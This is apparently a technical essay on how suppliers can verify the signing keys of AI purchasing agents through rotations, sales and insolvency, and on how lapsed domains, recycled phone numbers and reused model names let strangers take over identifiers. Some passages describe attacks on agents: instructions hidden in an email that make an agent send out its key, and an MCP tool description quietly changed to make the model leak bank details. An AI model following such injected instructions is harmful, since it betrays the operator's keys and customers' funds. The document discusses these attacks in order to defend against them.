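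It is better to attest that software than the model, because the software doesn't learn. The wholesaler could put the checking software, the contract and the signing key in one enclave and leave the model outside. The enclave would sign an order only if it met the contract's terms, such as the €20,000 limit and a list of approved delivery addresses. The supplier could then rely on those limits after any change of model, rented or not. The enclave's checks could not establish whether the wholesaler needed 5,000 boxes, and a new model might well decide that differently.

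## What should a counterparty do when a key changes?

Operators replace keys for many reasons, including program updates, leaks and broken servers. A supplier that deals with agents for long enough will therefore see new keys used under familiar names, and nearly all of these changes will be legitimate.

Suppose order 230 arrives under the purchasing agent's name. The signature doesn't match the key the supplier has on file, but it does match a new key enclosed with the order. The wholesaler may have moved the agent to another machine, or a thief may be ordering €18,000 of boxes for himself. System administrators and users of messaging apps have faced the same problem for years.

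### Trust on first use

Administrators and programs usually log in to remote machines with SSH (Secure Shell). Each server has a host key, which it uses to sign part of the opening exchange. At the first connection, the client has no saved key to compare the host key with, so it shows the user a fingerprint, a short hash of the key. If the user accepts it, the client saves the server's name and key in a file called known_hosts. At every later connection, it checks that the server's key matches the saved one.

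Miller (2026), in *Host key update mechanism for SSH*, an IETF draft, traces the term "trust on first use" to the SSH habit of accepting and saving a server's key on the first connection. An attacker who intercepts that connection gets his own key saved, while one who intercepts a later connection triggers a warning, in capital letters, that somebody may be eavesdropping or that the server's key may simply have changed. Under strict checking, the client also refuses to connect. Miller concedes that a client cannot tell an unannounced key change from a hijacked connection.

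On 24 March 2023, many developers saw this alarm at once. GitHub, where they store and share code, had found the private half of its RSA host key, one of several types it uses, in a public repository. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the exposure was brief and the company had no reason to believe anyone had abused the key, but it replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC. The new key had appeared briefly from about 02:30, during preparations, so some users could have seen the alarm before the official change.

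On a mailing list for developers of the Perl programming language, Dave Mitchell asked whether GitHub had changed its key or he was "seeing a genuine man-in-middle attack". In *Re: github changed ssh key?*, Mottram (2023) replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. Automated systems could not check with someone in this way, and on another mailing list, someone replying to Johnson's notice *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023) reported more than 100 emails about failed jobs.

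GitHub published its new key on its website, where other keys protect the connection. Signing the new key with the old one would not have shown that it was genuine, because anyone who had copied the old key could have signed a fake replacement.

For planned changes, Miller's draft describes a gentler method:

1. The client connects, and the server proves its identity with the old key.
2. Inside that session, the server lists all its host keys, including the new one.
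3. The client asks for proof that the server holds the new private key, and the server uses that key to sign the session's identifier.
4. The client saves the new key.
5. After a grace period, the operator removes the old key.

Step 3 stops a malicious server from listing another server's key and later forwarding the client's connection there, which would run the client's commands on the wrong server. The old key authenticates only the session in which the server announces the new key and does not sign the new key itself, so Miller warns that a key learned this way is never more trustworthy than the old one. A client that does not connect during the grace period still gets the alarm. OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, has supported such updates since version 6.8, and its client applies them by default, according to *How to rotate OpenSSH keys* (2023). An agent's counterparty would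 do better with a key event log, which it can check even if it missed the change.

### What people do with the warning

In Signal and WhatsApp, the company's server hands out each user's public key. A dishonest server could hand out an attacker's key instead, letting the attacker read each message and pass it on. Signal therefore shows both people in a chat a safety number computed from their two keys. If they compare it in person or by phone and it matches, nobody is intercepting the chat. WhatsApp offers the same comparison with a number or a QR code. When a contact's key changes, Signal posts a notice that the safety number has changed, and WhatsApp users can turn on a similar notice.

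Several research teams have staged attacks on volunteers to see whether they would use these checks. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues had 28 computer science students exchange messages with "Bob", a researcher in another room, and swapped the keys halfway through. Everyone noticed, because their messages stopped going out. Four accepted the new key without reading the text, and 21 failed to compare keys correctly. Thirteen of those 21 believed they had verified Bob, including six who thought that tapping "Accept" was the verification. The other seven students compared the keys and found a mismatch, but three of them thought the app was broken.

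Teaching people why to compare keys helps them do it, but the process is slow. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, asked 36 pairs of friends to send a credit card number safely through three apps. Among the 12 pairs told only about the threats, 14% of attempts to find and complete the key comparison succeeded. Among the other 24 pairs, who also learned why comparing keys matters, 79% did. On average, finding the check took 3.2 minutes and completing it took another 7.8. Most pairs told only about the threats relied on video calls or personal questions, which can confirm a friend's identity but can't rule out an eavesdropper.

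People's response also depends on the form of the notice. Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019), in *Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates into a problem*, simulated an attack on 45 pairs who were chatting about a holiday. When Signal only inserted a line into the chat, 4 of 30 people perceived a risk. When it held up their messages, 13 of 30 did in one version and 16 of 30 in another. Only five pairs compared safety numbers. One participant thought the notice meant Signal was improving its security. Wu and colleagues then rewrote the notices as a recommended "privacy check", and 6 of 15 new pairs completed it. Some of the others chose not to, because they didn't mind a stranger reading about a holiday.

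The stakes were higher in *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024). Its 18 participants played whistleblowers who had to send secret files to journalists, using contact details on business cards. They received €15 plus a bonus of up to €9, and lost the whole bonus if they sent files to the wrong person. Every journalist was an impostor, so every check against the cards failed. The app displayed a red banner, an idea from *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues), where it had led 90% of participants to the check.

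Seven people still sent files. Four of them saw the check fail, then asked the suspect about it in the same chat. One impostor claimed to have reinstalled Signal. The impostors sent the safety number of the current chat, so it matched the one on the participant's screen.

These were small laboratory studies, mostly of students, and a supplier's accounts department might do better. But careful people make the same mistake as the four whistleblowers, and so does an accounts clerk who emails an agent to ask whether its new key is genuine.

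### Why most warnings are false

People are usually right to ignore these warnings. Wu and colleagues note that most safety number changes happen because somebody reinstalled the app. They told their participants afterwards that nobody had ever reported a real attack of this kind on Signal.

Take 10,000 key changes, of which 5 are attacks. The figures are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works. If the supplier gets a warning for each change, a warning is right 0.05% of the time. Now suppose that 95% of honest changes carry a valid link to the old key, that attackers cannot forge one, and that the supplier gets warnings only about the rest. About 500 honest changes and all 5 attacks remain, so a warning is right about 1% of the time. In general,

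P(attack | no link) = a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − L)),

where a is the share of changes that are attacks and L is the share of honest changes with a valid link. The table adds the cost of checking each warning, at the 11 minutes that Vaziripour and colleagues measured.

| | Warning on every change | Warning only without a valid link |
|---|---|---|
| Honest changes that cause a warning | 9,995 | about 500 |
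| Attacks that cause a warning | 5 | 5 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 0.05% | about 1% |
| Time to check all warnings | about 1,830 hours | about 93 hours |
| Time per attack found | about 370 hours | about 19 hours |

A 1% chance that an unlinked key change is an attack can justify a phone call from the supplier. If the call costs €15 in staff time and an attack would cost the full value of the order, calling about an unlinked change is worthwhile for any order above roughly €1,500. If the supplier had to call about every change, the order would need to exceed €30,000, which is more than the purchasing agent may spend.

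Operators can greatly improve these odds by linking more of their changes. If L rises from 95% to 99.5%, about 50 honest changes remain unlinked, and 9% of warnings are correct. The example doesn't hold if a thief has stolen the key that authorises changes, because the thief can then produce a valid link, which triggers no warning.

### Refusing every unexplained change

The supplier could avoid the phone calls by refusing all 505 unlinked changes, but it would turn away about 500 honest customers to stop 5 thieves. Browser makers tried something similar for websites and abandoned it.

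Under HTTP public key pinning, standardised in 2015, a website sent each visitor's browser the hashes of the keys it intended to use and a time limit. Until the limit expired, the browser refused any connection that used none of those keys, even if the site had a valid certificate. This protected visitors when a certificate authority wrongly gave an impostor a certificate. The standard also required each site to include the hash of a spare key, much as the owner of a KERI log publishes the hash of the next key.

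A site owner who lost both keys, or renewed the certificate with an unlisted key, locked out returning visitors. The owner could not send them a corrected list, because their browsers would not connect to the site. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also pin his own keys, so that visitors stayed locked out after the owner recovered it. Few sites adopted pinning. Google removed it from Chrome in 2019, and Mozilla turned it off in Firefox a year later. Browsers now rely more on public logs of certificates, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested.

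An agent's identifier can fail the same way. If the wholesaler loses the pre-rotated key for its agent, it cannot make the next key change, and suppliers who accept only linked keys will refuse any replacement. Those suppliers need a way to resume business with an honest customer who has lost a key.

### Letting the owner check

Public logs also help with messaging keys, an approach called key transparency. Yen (2026) admits in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* that a contact cannot tell a hostile key change from a legitimate one, which is far more common. But the account owner knows whether she changed her key, and key transparency lets her see every key the server has given out in her name.

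Signal's server adds each key change to a log that can only grow, indexed so that a lookup among a billion entries examines at most about 30. Outside auditors check that each new version contains everything in the previous version plus one entry before signing it. They sign only one version at each step, so the server cannot show one log to Alice and a different one to Bob. Alice's app regularly looks up her own entries. If it finds a key she never created, she can warn Bob through another channel. Bob's app checks Alice's entry when he asks it to, and he should repeat the check, because an attacker might insert a false key and later restore the real one.

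WhatsApp has used key transparency since 2023, and Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) describes its extension to Messenger, with Cloudflare as auditor. Messenger's directory publishes a new version about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys, or well over 100 million a day. This volume suggests that asking people to inspect key changes by hand would be impractical.

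Signal launched its version in August 2026. The app requires signatures no more than seven days old from three auditors, run by Signal, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits (Trail of Bits, 2026). A malicious server could therefore show different users different logs for up to a week before their apps began to warn them. That is a short time for a private conversation, but the supplier could easily have shipped €18,000 of boxes by then.

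The log also can't show who controls an account. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that the feature does not prevent impersonation or account compromise. A thief who takes over Alice's account can register a key in the ordinary way, and the auditors will sign the entry. The check also doesn't work for a contact whose phone number the app lacks.

Agents could use the same method. An ERC-8004 registry gives every supplier the same record of an agent's wallet changes, so the wholesaler could run a small program that alerts its staff to any change they did not make. If the supplier knows that the wholesaler monitors the registry this way, it could treat a linked change that has gone unchallenged for some days as safer than one made this morning.

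### Accept, hold or refuse

For order 230, the supplier needs rules that its software can apply on most days without human help. Holding an order means keeping it open but not shipping it until somebody has confirmed the new key through another channel.

| What the supplier finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A valid link to the old key, the same controller and an ordinary order | Accept, and record the change |
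| A valid link, together with a new controller, delivery address or bank account | Hold |
| No link to the old key | Hold, or ship if the order is small |
| A report that a thief has the old key, and a new key that only the old one vouches for | Hold |
| A link that fails its check, or two conflicting versions of the log | Refuse the new key until the owner has resolved the problem |
| A new order signed with a revoked key | Refuse |

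A counterparty should call the wholesaler about a change of address, even when the key change looks perfect. An honest wholesaler sometimes opens a new warehouse, but a thief with a stolen key has to redirect the goods or the money to profit from it.

The other channel must be one the supplier knew before the key changed, such as the phone number on the original contract. The number printed on order 230 won't help, and neither will a message to the agent. Two participants in a pilot study by Häring and colleagues accepted one impostor and then asked him to confirm the safety number of another, so the supplier shouldn't let one unconfirmed agent vouch for a second.

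By the earlier arithmetic, the supplier could ship anything under €1,500 without a call. It should apply that limit to the total value of everything it ships under the unconfirmed key, because a thief who guessed a per-order limit could place twenty orders of €1,400.

If the supplier uses its own AI agent to take orders, ordinary software should check the keys and place the hold, and the model should not be able to lift it. An impostor can send the model a plausible story about a broken server, and similar stories persuaded people who had money at stake. A member of staff should make the call. The hold should cover only the agent whose key changed. After GitHub's change, strict checking stopped whole automated jobs, and an operator who receives a hundred failure notices has a strong incentive to turn the checking off.

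### A new model behind the same key

None of these rules would have detected the overnight swap, because order 201 came with the same key as order 200. SSH has the same limitation. An administrator can replace every program on a server, and clients will show no warning as long as the host key stays the same. The supplier may therefore phone the wholesaler about a harmless change of server, but get no warning when a new model starts negotiating quite differently.

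One partial answer comes from the practice of pinning the descriptions of tools that agents use. When an agent connects to a tool through MCP, the tool's server sends the tool's name, description and input format. The agent's software passes this text to the model, which may follow any instructions in it. Suppose the wholesaler approves a price-lookup tool described as "returns the current price of a product". A month later, the tool's provider adds a sentence telling the model to include the customer's bank details in every request. Security researchers call this kind of change a "rug pull".

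To catch it, the agent's software computes a hash when the wholesaler approves the tool,

h = H(name ‖ description ‖ input format),

and repeats the calculation at each connection. If the result differs, it disables the tool until a person has read the new text. This is trust on first use applied to a description. A tool that was malicious from the start passes, and a corrected spelling mistake causes an alarm.

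The supplier could pin the purchasing agent's signed card or latest version entry in the same way. It would then notice any change the wholesaler declared, but not an undeclared swap. If the pinned text named the model, Microsoft's model router could break the pin several times a day by switching models. The supplier would do better to pin the list of models in the router's pool and have the wholesaler send a new list whenever Microsoft changes it.

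## Who holds an agent's keys when the operator changes or fails?

A supplier that phones the wholesaler about an unfamiliar key needs to reach somebody who controls the agent's keys and knows what has happened to them. That person may have changed jobs, or a new owner may have replaced the whole IT department. The wholesaler may have gone out of business while its agent kept sending orders. How much harm follows depends largely on where the wholesaler stored the keys.

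### Six places for a signing key

The simplest arrangement leaves the key in a file that the agent's own program can read. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and the model follows them, the agent can send him the key, and he can keep signing orders from his own computer after the wholesaler has repaired the agent. An employee who looked after the server can also take a copy unnoticed when he leaves.

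The alternatives keep the key away from the model. A hardware security module is a device that signs on request and is designed never to release its keys. A cloud platform's key service does the same behind an account login. With an owner's wallet, a person approves signatures on a phone or small device. Split keys are stored as shares on separate machines, and a set number of them, such as two of three, must cooperate on each signature without ever assembling the whole key. The last option is a protected enclave.

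| Where the key is | Who can sign as the agent | What a hijacked agent can do | What a departing employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files | Anyone who copies them | Send the key to the attacker | Keep a copy |
| The operator's hardware module | Anyone with a working login to the module | Get bad orders signed until somebody cuts it off | Use any login the company forgets to cancel |
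| A platform's key service | Whoever controls the cloud account, and possibly the provider | Get bad orders signed until somebody cuts it off | Lock the company out, if he ran the account |
| An owner's wallet | Whoever has the device or its backup phrase | Submit a bad order to an owner who may approve it unread | Keep the backup phrase |
| Split keys | Enough share holders acting together | Contribute one share, which is enough if the other machines sign automatically | Keep one share |
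| A protected enclave | Any program the enclave's rules accept | Get any order signed that passes the enclave's checks | Release a malicious version, if he had the developer's key |

All five alternatives make the key harder to copy, so an attack usually ends when the wholesaler stops the agent. They do much less to prevent misuse before then. A hardware module will sign a hijacked agent's order for 5,000 boxes just as it would a genuine one, unless other software first checks the amount and delivery address. For an agent with a €20,000 limit, those checks probably protect the wholesaler more than an expensive device would.

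Some of these arrangements also get weaker as staff come and go. If two of three share holders leave and the company never issues new shares, those two can still sign as the agent. With a key service, the provider may close the account and eventually delete the key if the wholesaler stops paying.

### Signing orders and changing keys

Whoever signs the agent's orders should not also be able to decide which key is valid. Signing orders happens many times a week on a machine connected to the internet, but deciding which key is valid happens perhaps twice a year, so the keys used for that decision can stay in a safe the rest of the time.

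KERI, the key log design with pre-rotated keys, extends this separation to a firm that pays somebody else to run its agent, an arrangement Trust over IP calls custodial rotation. Suppose the wholesaler hires a hosting company. The host generates three signing keys with a weight of 1/2 each, so any two can sign. The wholesaler generates three rotation keys, keeps them and sends the host only their hashes. The host writes the hashes into the first entry of the log, signs the entry and runs the agent.

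To change hosts, the wholesaler publishes a rotation that reveals the three rotation keys with a signing weight of zero, lists three signing keys from the new host at 1/2 each, and adds hashes of three new rotation keys. The wholesaler and the new host each sign it with two of their keys. The old host can't block the change because it takes no part in the rotation.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. Because the host writes the first entry, a dishonest host could insert hashes of its own keys and take full control of the identifier. The wholesaler should therefore check that entry before it gives anyone the agent's name. Also, if the wholesaler later loses two of its three rotation keys, it can never remove the host, which can keep signing as the agent indefinitely.

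ERC-8004, the Ethereum registry, splits control of an agent between the owner of its token and the agent's wallet. According to Quicknode, the owner typically keeps their key in a custody service or requires several signatures, while the running agent holds the wallet's key, which is replaced if it leaks. The owner can clear the wallet without appointing another, which works as an off switch for a hijacked agent. Quicknode advises clients to treat anything signed in the agent's name as unverified while the wallet field is empty.

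The rule clears the wallet on a sale only if the token moves to a new address. If somebody buys the wholesaler as a company, the token stays at the same address and the old wallet's key keeps working, including any copy a dismissed employee kept. The same may happen under ERC-8217, where control of the agent passes with a second token.

Some developers worry more about depending on the custodian. A participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* complained of a "financial identity locked to a custodian's signing key", which an agent cannot take elsewhere. Another replied with a draft, ERC-8226, under which a verified principal gives an agent authority with a defined scope, spending cap and end date. If the principal disappeared, the authority would still expire on that date without anyone having to withdraw it.

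### Recovery, and the attack each method allows

Trust over IP points out that if an identifier is controlled only by cryptography, its owner cannot regain control once a thief has fully captured the root keys, because no institution can replace them the way a bank replaces a forgotten PIN. Owners have to arrange recovery in advance, and every arrangement gives someone else a possible way to get the keys.

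KERI's reserve keys are one such arrangement. Trust over IP suggests that an escrow service could hold one and use it only when the escrow agreement allows. In the earlier example, the three main keys have a weight of 1/2 each, the two reserves have 1/4 each, and the threshold is 1. Two escrow firms holding the reserves can't take over the identifier, because their combined weight is only 1/2. For the same reason, they can't rescue it if all three main key holders disappear, which may well happen when a company fails. Raising the reserves to 1/2 each would let the firms rescue the identifier, but would also let them take it over at any time. Their signatures would meet the threshold whether or not the wholesaler was bankrupt, so only the contract would restrain them.

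A threshold can also contain smaller thresholds. A director's weight of 1/2 might require signatures from any two of her phone, her laptop and a device in a safe. If she loses the phone, she can still sign with the other two without involving an escrow firm, and a thief who steals only the phone cannot use her weight.

Some blockchain wallets use guardians, people or firms that can jointly replace the owner's key, often after a delay in which the current owner may object. An attacker can try to persuade enough guardians that the owner has lost her phone. Companies have a further problem, because they tend to choose their own managers as guardians, and managers often leave together after a takeover.

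In Bluesky's identifier method, did:plc, a higher-ranked rotation key can cancel a change made by a lower-ranked one, but only within 72 hours, according to PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025). If the wholesaler keeps the higher-ranked key in a safe and gives the lower-ranked one to its host, a thief who steals the host's key can replace all the keys with his own. The wholesaler then has 72 hours to sign a new entry with the key from the safe, continuing from the last legitimate entry. When it does, the directory discards the thief's entry and everything after it. The higher-ranked key can also cancel an entry that would permanently close the identifier, within the same 72 hours.

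If a thief acts on the Thursday evening before Easter, the limit will have passed by the time the office reopens on Tuesday, so the wholesaler needs an alarm that reaches somebody at weekends. According to PLC Directory, its server could also present the wrong branch of a forked history.

The override also lets a dishonest seller take an agent back. The seller could sign the transfer to the buyer with its second key, collect the money, and cancel the transfer the next day with its first. A buyer can guard against this by requiring the first key to sign the transfer, because no higher key can then cancel it, or by holding back payment for three days. The supplier may not see any of this, because the identifier's public document omits the rotation keys and only the operation log shows that they have changed hands.

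Many owners never hold a rotation key. According to AT Protocol's *Account Recovery*, a guide to the protocol behind Bluesky, the server that hosts an account normally has the only one. A user can add her own key with higher priority, and can then move the account even if the host has shut down, provided she has backups of her data. Adding the key requires her password and a code sent by email, so an attacker who had both could presumably add one too.

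### The wholesaler is sold

Suppose a packaging group buys the wholesaler in March. It buys the whole company, so the same legal entity still owes the supplier money and the agent's contracts remain in force. In April, however, the IT manager who set up the purchasing agent leaves, along with two directors who held rotation keys.

The group's own staff should generate new keys, and the current holders should sign one last rotation that names the new signing keys and the hashes of the new rotation keys. After that, the old holders can't add to the log. Getting copies of the old keys wouldn't make the group safe, because the people who hand them over may keep copies.

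Holders of the old keys could still use them to create a rival version of the last rotation and present it to a supplier that has no copy of the genuine one. Trust over IP therefore recommends getting a signed receipt for the genuine version from whoever needs protection. The group could collect one from each of the wholesaler's main suppliers. If a supplier later lost its records and received the forgery, the group could show it the receipt it had signed.

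Where several agents share an API key, the group can't cut off one agent, or one former employee who knows the key, without stopping the rest.

If the group had bought only the agent and the customer list, the supplier would have a new debtor, and the group would have to issue its own ordering credential. The agent's identifier might not be transferable at all, because if the wholesaler had made the agent a delegate of its company identifier, the agent's first log entry would bind it to that company permanently. Delegation protects the agent well against theft, but it doesn't suit an owner who expects to sell agents separately.

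### Then it fails

In November the wholesaler becomes insolvent, and a liquidator takes control of the company to sell what it owns and pay its creditors. The purchasing agent's software has no record of the insolvency, so it keeps ordering boxes when stock is low. If the supplier ships on thirty days' credit, it will probably lose most of what it is owed.

The liquidator should stop the agent from signing anything new and keep everything that lets others check what it signed before. Creditors will need those records to prove their claims.

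| | After the sale | After the insolvency |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and recovery keys | The old holders sign control over to new keys | The liquidator does the same, then closes the identifier |
| Everyday signing key | Replace it | Revoke it |
| Ordering credential | Check who can renew it, and reissue it if the limits change | Revoke it |
| Hardware module, cloud account, domain name | Transfer the administrator's access and cancel old logins | Keep paying until creditors have checked their records, then erase the keys |
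| Key log, version list, list of withdrawn credentials | Hand over complete | Keep public, and give a copy to an archive |
| Agent's memory | Hand over with the agent | Keep as evidence, and remove it from any equipment for sale |

All this depends on the liquidator finding the keys. If the rotation keys were on a laptop that a director took home, the liquidator can only switch off the servers and write to every supplier it knows of. A supplier should therefore check the official insolvency notices for its customers' names, because a customer's signature can still be valid after the customer becomes insolvent.

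Short-lived credentials are most useful when an operator such as a wholesaler fails, because they expire soon after its computers shut down. A longer-lived credential, such as one valid until 31 December, would still pass its supplier's checks, and the wholesaler may have nobody left to revoke it.

### Agents that nobody administers

The liquidator may not know about every agent. The wholesaler had a second one that bought pallets, and somebody in marketing may have set up a third. As long as a company card or a prepaid account covers the bills, an agent the liquidator has missed keeps running, with nobody to replace a leaked key or answer the phone.

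An agent whose operator has failed may not keep the same model, because a platform's automatic upgrade could give it new weights with nobody left to test them. Its counterparties would still see the same name and key.

On ERC-8004, losing the owner's key is worse than losing the wallet's key. The owner can replace a lost wallet, but if the owner's key is lost, nobody can clear the wallet, and whoever has the wallet's key can sign as a registered agent indefinitely. Xiong and colleagues found that more than half of the registrations on Ethereum pointed to no file, which suggests that many entries are unmaintained, though some probably never belonged to a working agent.

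The wholesaler can prepare for agents it may later forget. If it made each agent a delegate of the company's identifier, the liquidator could close that identifier with a single entry, and suppliers using did:keri would treat all the delegates as abandoned. This works only if the staff who set up the agents followed the company's procedure, and forgotten agents are the least likely to have gone through it.

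### How domain names survive a failed operator

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has for years dealt with operators that disappear. A registry runs a domain ending, such as .wed, and keeps the master list of the names in it. Registrars sell those names to the public. Both must deposit copies of their registration data with an outside escrow agent, so that a successor can see who owns each name.

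According to the trade news site Domain Incite, when the domain registrar AlpNames went out of business in 2019, ICANN moved about 350,000 of its .gdn names to another registrar, Key-Systems. Most of those names had no lasting owner to protect, and by April 2021 Key-Systems had fewer than 300 of them. Spamhaus, which tracks spam, had by then ranked .gdn among the most spam-friendly of the new domain endings.

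For registries, ICANN keeps emergency operators under contract, currently Nominet in Britain, CIRA in Canada and CNNIC in China. ICANN (2017) lists five critical functions that can trigger a takeover if they stay down too long:

- answering lookups for registered names
- running the system through which registrars add and change names
- running the public directory of registrations, known as Whois
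- depositing data in escrow
- keeping the list of names properly signed

Domain Incite reports that the limit for Whois is 24 hours of downtime in a week. A financial bond from each registry pays for the emergency operator, even if the registry goes bankrupt.

The first takeover happened on 8 December 2017. Atgron, a small American company, sold .wed names to engaged couples for about $50 a year and planned to charge $30,000 to renew after the second year, to free the names for other couples. Only one registrar agreed to sell them. With 39 names left and its technical contract running out, Atgron turned off its Whois for a week. Domain Incite reports that it did this to qualify for the takeover and keep its customers' names working.

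The company behind .desi gave up in July 2023 after selling few names, according to Domain Incite. ICANN's *DESI to Be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program* (2023) announced that October that an emergency operator would take over at the company's request to keep nearly 1,900 names running. A third rescue covered .nowruz, which had about a dozen names, after its technical provider ended the contract and turned off its services.

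These rescues kept the names working, but ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) explains that owners can't renew a name while its top-level domain is under emergency operation. It sets a goal of finding a permanent operator by the end of that year. IANA's *Delegation Record for .WED*, last updated in January 2025, still pointed to the emergency service. ICANN also doesn't always take over a registry when it could. The .gdn registry exceeded the Whois limit several times between 2018 and 2022, and ICANN sent it warnings. By 2022, .gdn had about 11,000 names, far more than any top-level domain ICANN has taken over.

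Escrow suits registration data because an escrow firm can't use a copy of the data to pose as the registry, whereas it could use a copy of a private key to pose as the key's owner. An operator that wants similar protection for an agent should give the firm a separate reserve key with its own weight, so that the log shows when the firm has used it.

ICANN's main advantage is that it can act from the level above. The internet's root list can direct lookups for .wed to another operator's servers and authenticate that operator's new signing keys, so nobody needs Atgron's. KERI has no such level. Even a company that has delegated an identifier to its agent can't replace the agent's keys alone, because a rotation also needs the agent's own pre-rotated key. Did:web comes closer, since a liquidator who controls the website can publish new keys there, but a hacker who gains control of the site can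 do the same.

The purchasing agent probably doesn't need anyone to take it over. When a company gives up a top-level domain that it used only for its own brand, ICANN usually removes the domain, because nobody else has names there. An agent that buys boxes for a single wholesaler can be retired in the same way, as long as its records survive.

A platform that hosts agents for thousands of firms is more like .desi. Under AT Protocol's default, the host has the only rotation key, so if the platform failed, its customers would depend on a liquidator cooperating before the servers shut down. With custodial rotation, each customer could appoint a new host the same day.

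## How are long-lived identifiers taken over?

A domain name stays registered only while somebody pays for it. Suppose a failed wholesaler's liquidator lets wholesaler.example lapse in January and a stranger buys it in April. The wholesaler's purchasing agent had the identifier did:web:wholesaler.example:purchasing, so its DID document had a fixed address on the wholesaler's website. The stranger publishes a new document at that address with his own key in it, then orders €18,000 of boxes from a supplier that hasn't heard of the insolvency. When the supplier looks up the identifier, it gets the stranger's key, so the signature on the order passes the check.

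The stranger didn't need to steal a key, because the supplier identified the wholesaler by its domain name, and the name stopped identifying the wholesaler when the registration lapsed. The registrar knew that the domain had a new owner but not which firms relied on it, and those firms had no reason to ask. Researchers have measured the same failure with phone numbers, email addresses, AI models and office accounts. None of their measurements covers agents' identifiers, but several of these identifiers contain a domain or account name that can lapse in the same way.

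### Phone numbers and email domains

American phone companies disconnect about 35 million numbers a year and give most of them to new customers. Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, tested what a new customer could do with an old number. They opened one prepaid account at Verizon and one at T-Mobile, and recorded the numbers each company's website offered to customers changing theirs. Never-used numbers tend to come in consecutive runs, so Lee and Narayanan focused on blocks where no two available numbers were within 10 of each other. They took all 159 numbers from those blocks at Verizon and a random 100 at T-Mobile.

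Researchers typed 259 phone numbers into the account recovery pages of Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Yahoo, and stopped as soon as the page revealed whether an account existed. They found that 171 of the numbers still led to an account on at least one site. Because they went no further, they don't know how many accounts a thief could have taken over, but they are sure that 68 of the numbers led to Yahoo or AOL accounts that anyone holding the number could seize.

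The sample deliberately favoured recycled numbers, so 171 out of 259 is not the rate for all available numbers. To estimate how many recycled numbers Verizon had on offer, Lee and Narayanan used

R = P × H(P) / H(S).

P is the number of available phone numbers, an estimated 1.8 million. H(P) is the share of these for which a people-search website returned a past owner, about 34%, and H(S) is the share among the numbers that looked recycled, about 60%. The formula gives roughly a million recycled numbers, with a 95% confidence interval from 420,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes that a search for a brand-new number never returns a past owner.

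Lee and Narayanan also took over 200 recycled phone numbers and monitored them for a week. Nearly 10% received private or security-related messages meant for the previous owner. An agent's former counterparties could likewise send price lists or bank details to whoever now holds its old address.

Email addresses on a private domain can be taken over in a similar way. An attacker who buys the domain after it lapses can set up a mail server, ask a website to reset the old owner's password, and receive the reset message. This is especially dangerous on npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python code, because whoever controls a package's account can send an update to everyone who uses the package.

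Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, extracted 93,000 domains from the maintainers' email addresses in the records of 1.63 million npm packages. A bulk search at the registrar GoDaddy reported 5,346 of the domains as available, but when the researchers checked each of these by hand, they found only 2,818 for sale. Maintainers with addresses at those domains owned 8,494 packages, which averaged 53,000 downloads over the previous year.

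Not all of these packages were open to theft. A simple reset would fail if the maintainer had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof besides the password, or used a different address for their npm account. On the other hand, a bulk search that was wrong so often may also have missed lapsed domains. This kind of takeover has happened on PyPI, where somebody bought the domain behind the ctx package in 2022 and used it to deliver malware, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*.

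### Model names and office accounts

An agent that downloads its model by name can receive a different model if someone else takes over the name. Developers publish models on Hugging Face under names that combine the author and the model, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1, and other developers' programs download them by those names. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that after an author deleted an account, anyone could register the author's name and upload a different model under the old full name.

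A company acquisition makes the problem harder to notice. If one firm buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so programs that use the old names keep working. If the firm then deletes the old account, a stranger can register it, and any model he uploads under an old name takes precedence over the redirect. If the models had not been transferred, deleting the account would have caused an error that somebody might investigate.

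Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on Google's Vertex AI, a service that lets customers run Hugging Face models. They looked for models that Google still offered although the authors' accounts were gone, registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to reusable names. These were demonstrations, and they don't report any criminal use of the method.

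If the wholesaler's server downloaded the agent's model by name, an attacker could replace the weights without changing the agent's name, prompt or key. Code hidden in the replacement weights could also copy the key if the key was in a file on the same machine.

Failed companies also leave behind accounts on other firms' services. When an employee clicks "Sign in with Google" on a service such as Slack, Google sends the service the employee's email address and company domain. Many services identify the user by those two facts alone. Dylan Ayrey, a researcher at Truffle Security, bought the domain of one defunct start-up. He could not read former employees' old emails, but he could log in to their accounts on ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and personnel systems that held social security numbers.

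In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey estimates that 10 million accounts are vulnerable. He found more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale and assumed that each company had had 10 employees using 10 services each. This estimate is much less certain than the login itself, since he tested one domain and some of the other companies may have closed their accounts properly.

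Google closed Ayrey's report as "won't fix" in October 2024. In December, after a security conference accepted his talk, Google reopened the report and paid him $1,337. Computing's *Vulnerability in Google’s OAuth System exposes millions to risk* quotes a Google spokesperson who recommended that customers shut down their domains properly and services identify each user by "sub", an account identifier that Google also sends. The first recommendation is sound, but a company in liquidation may have nobody left to follow it.

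### Buying a trusted name

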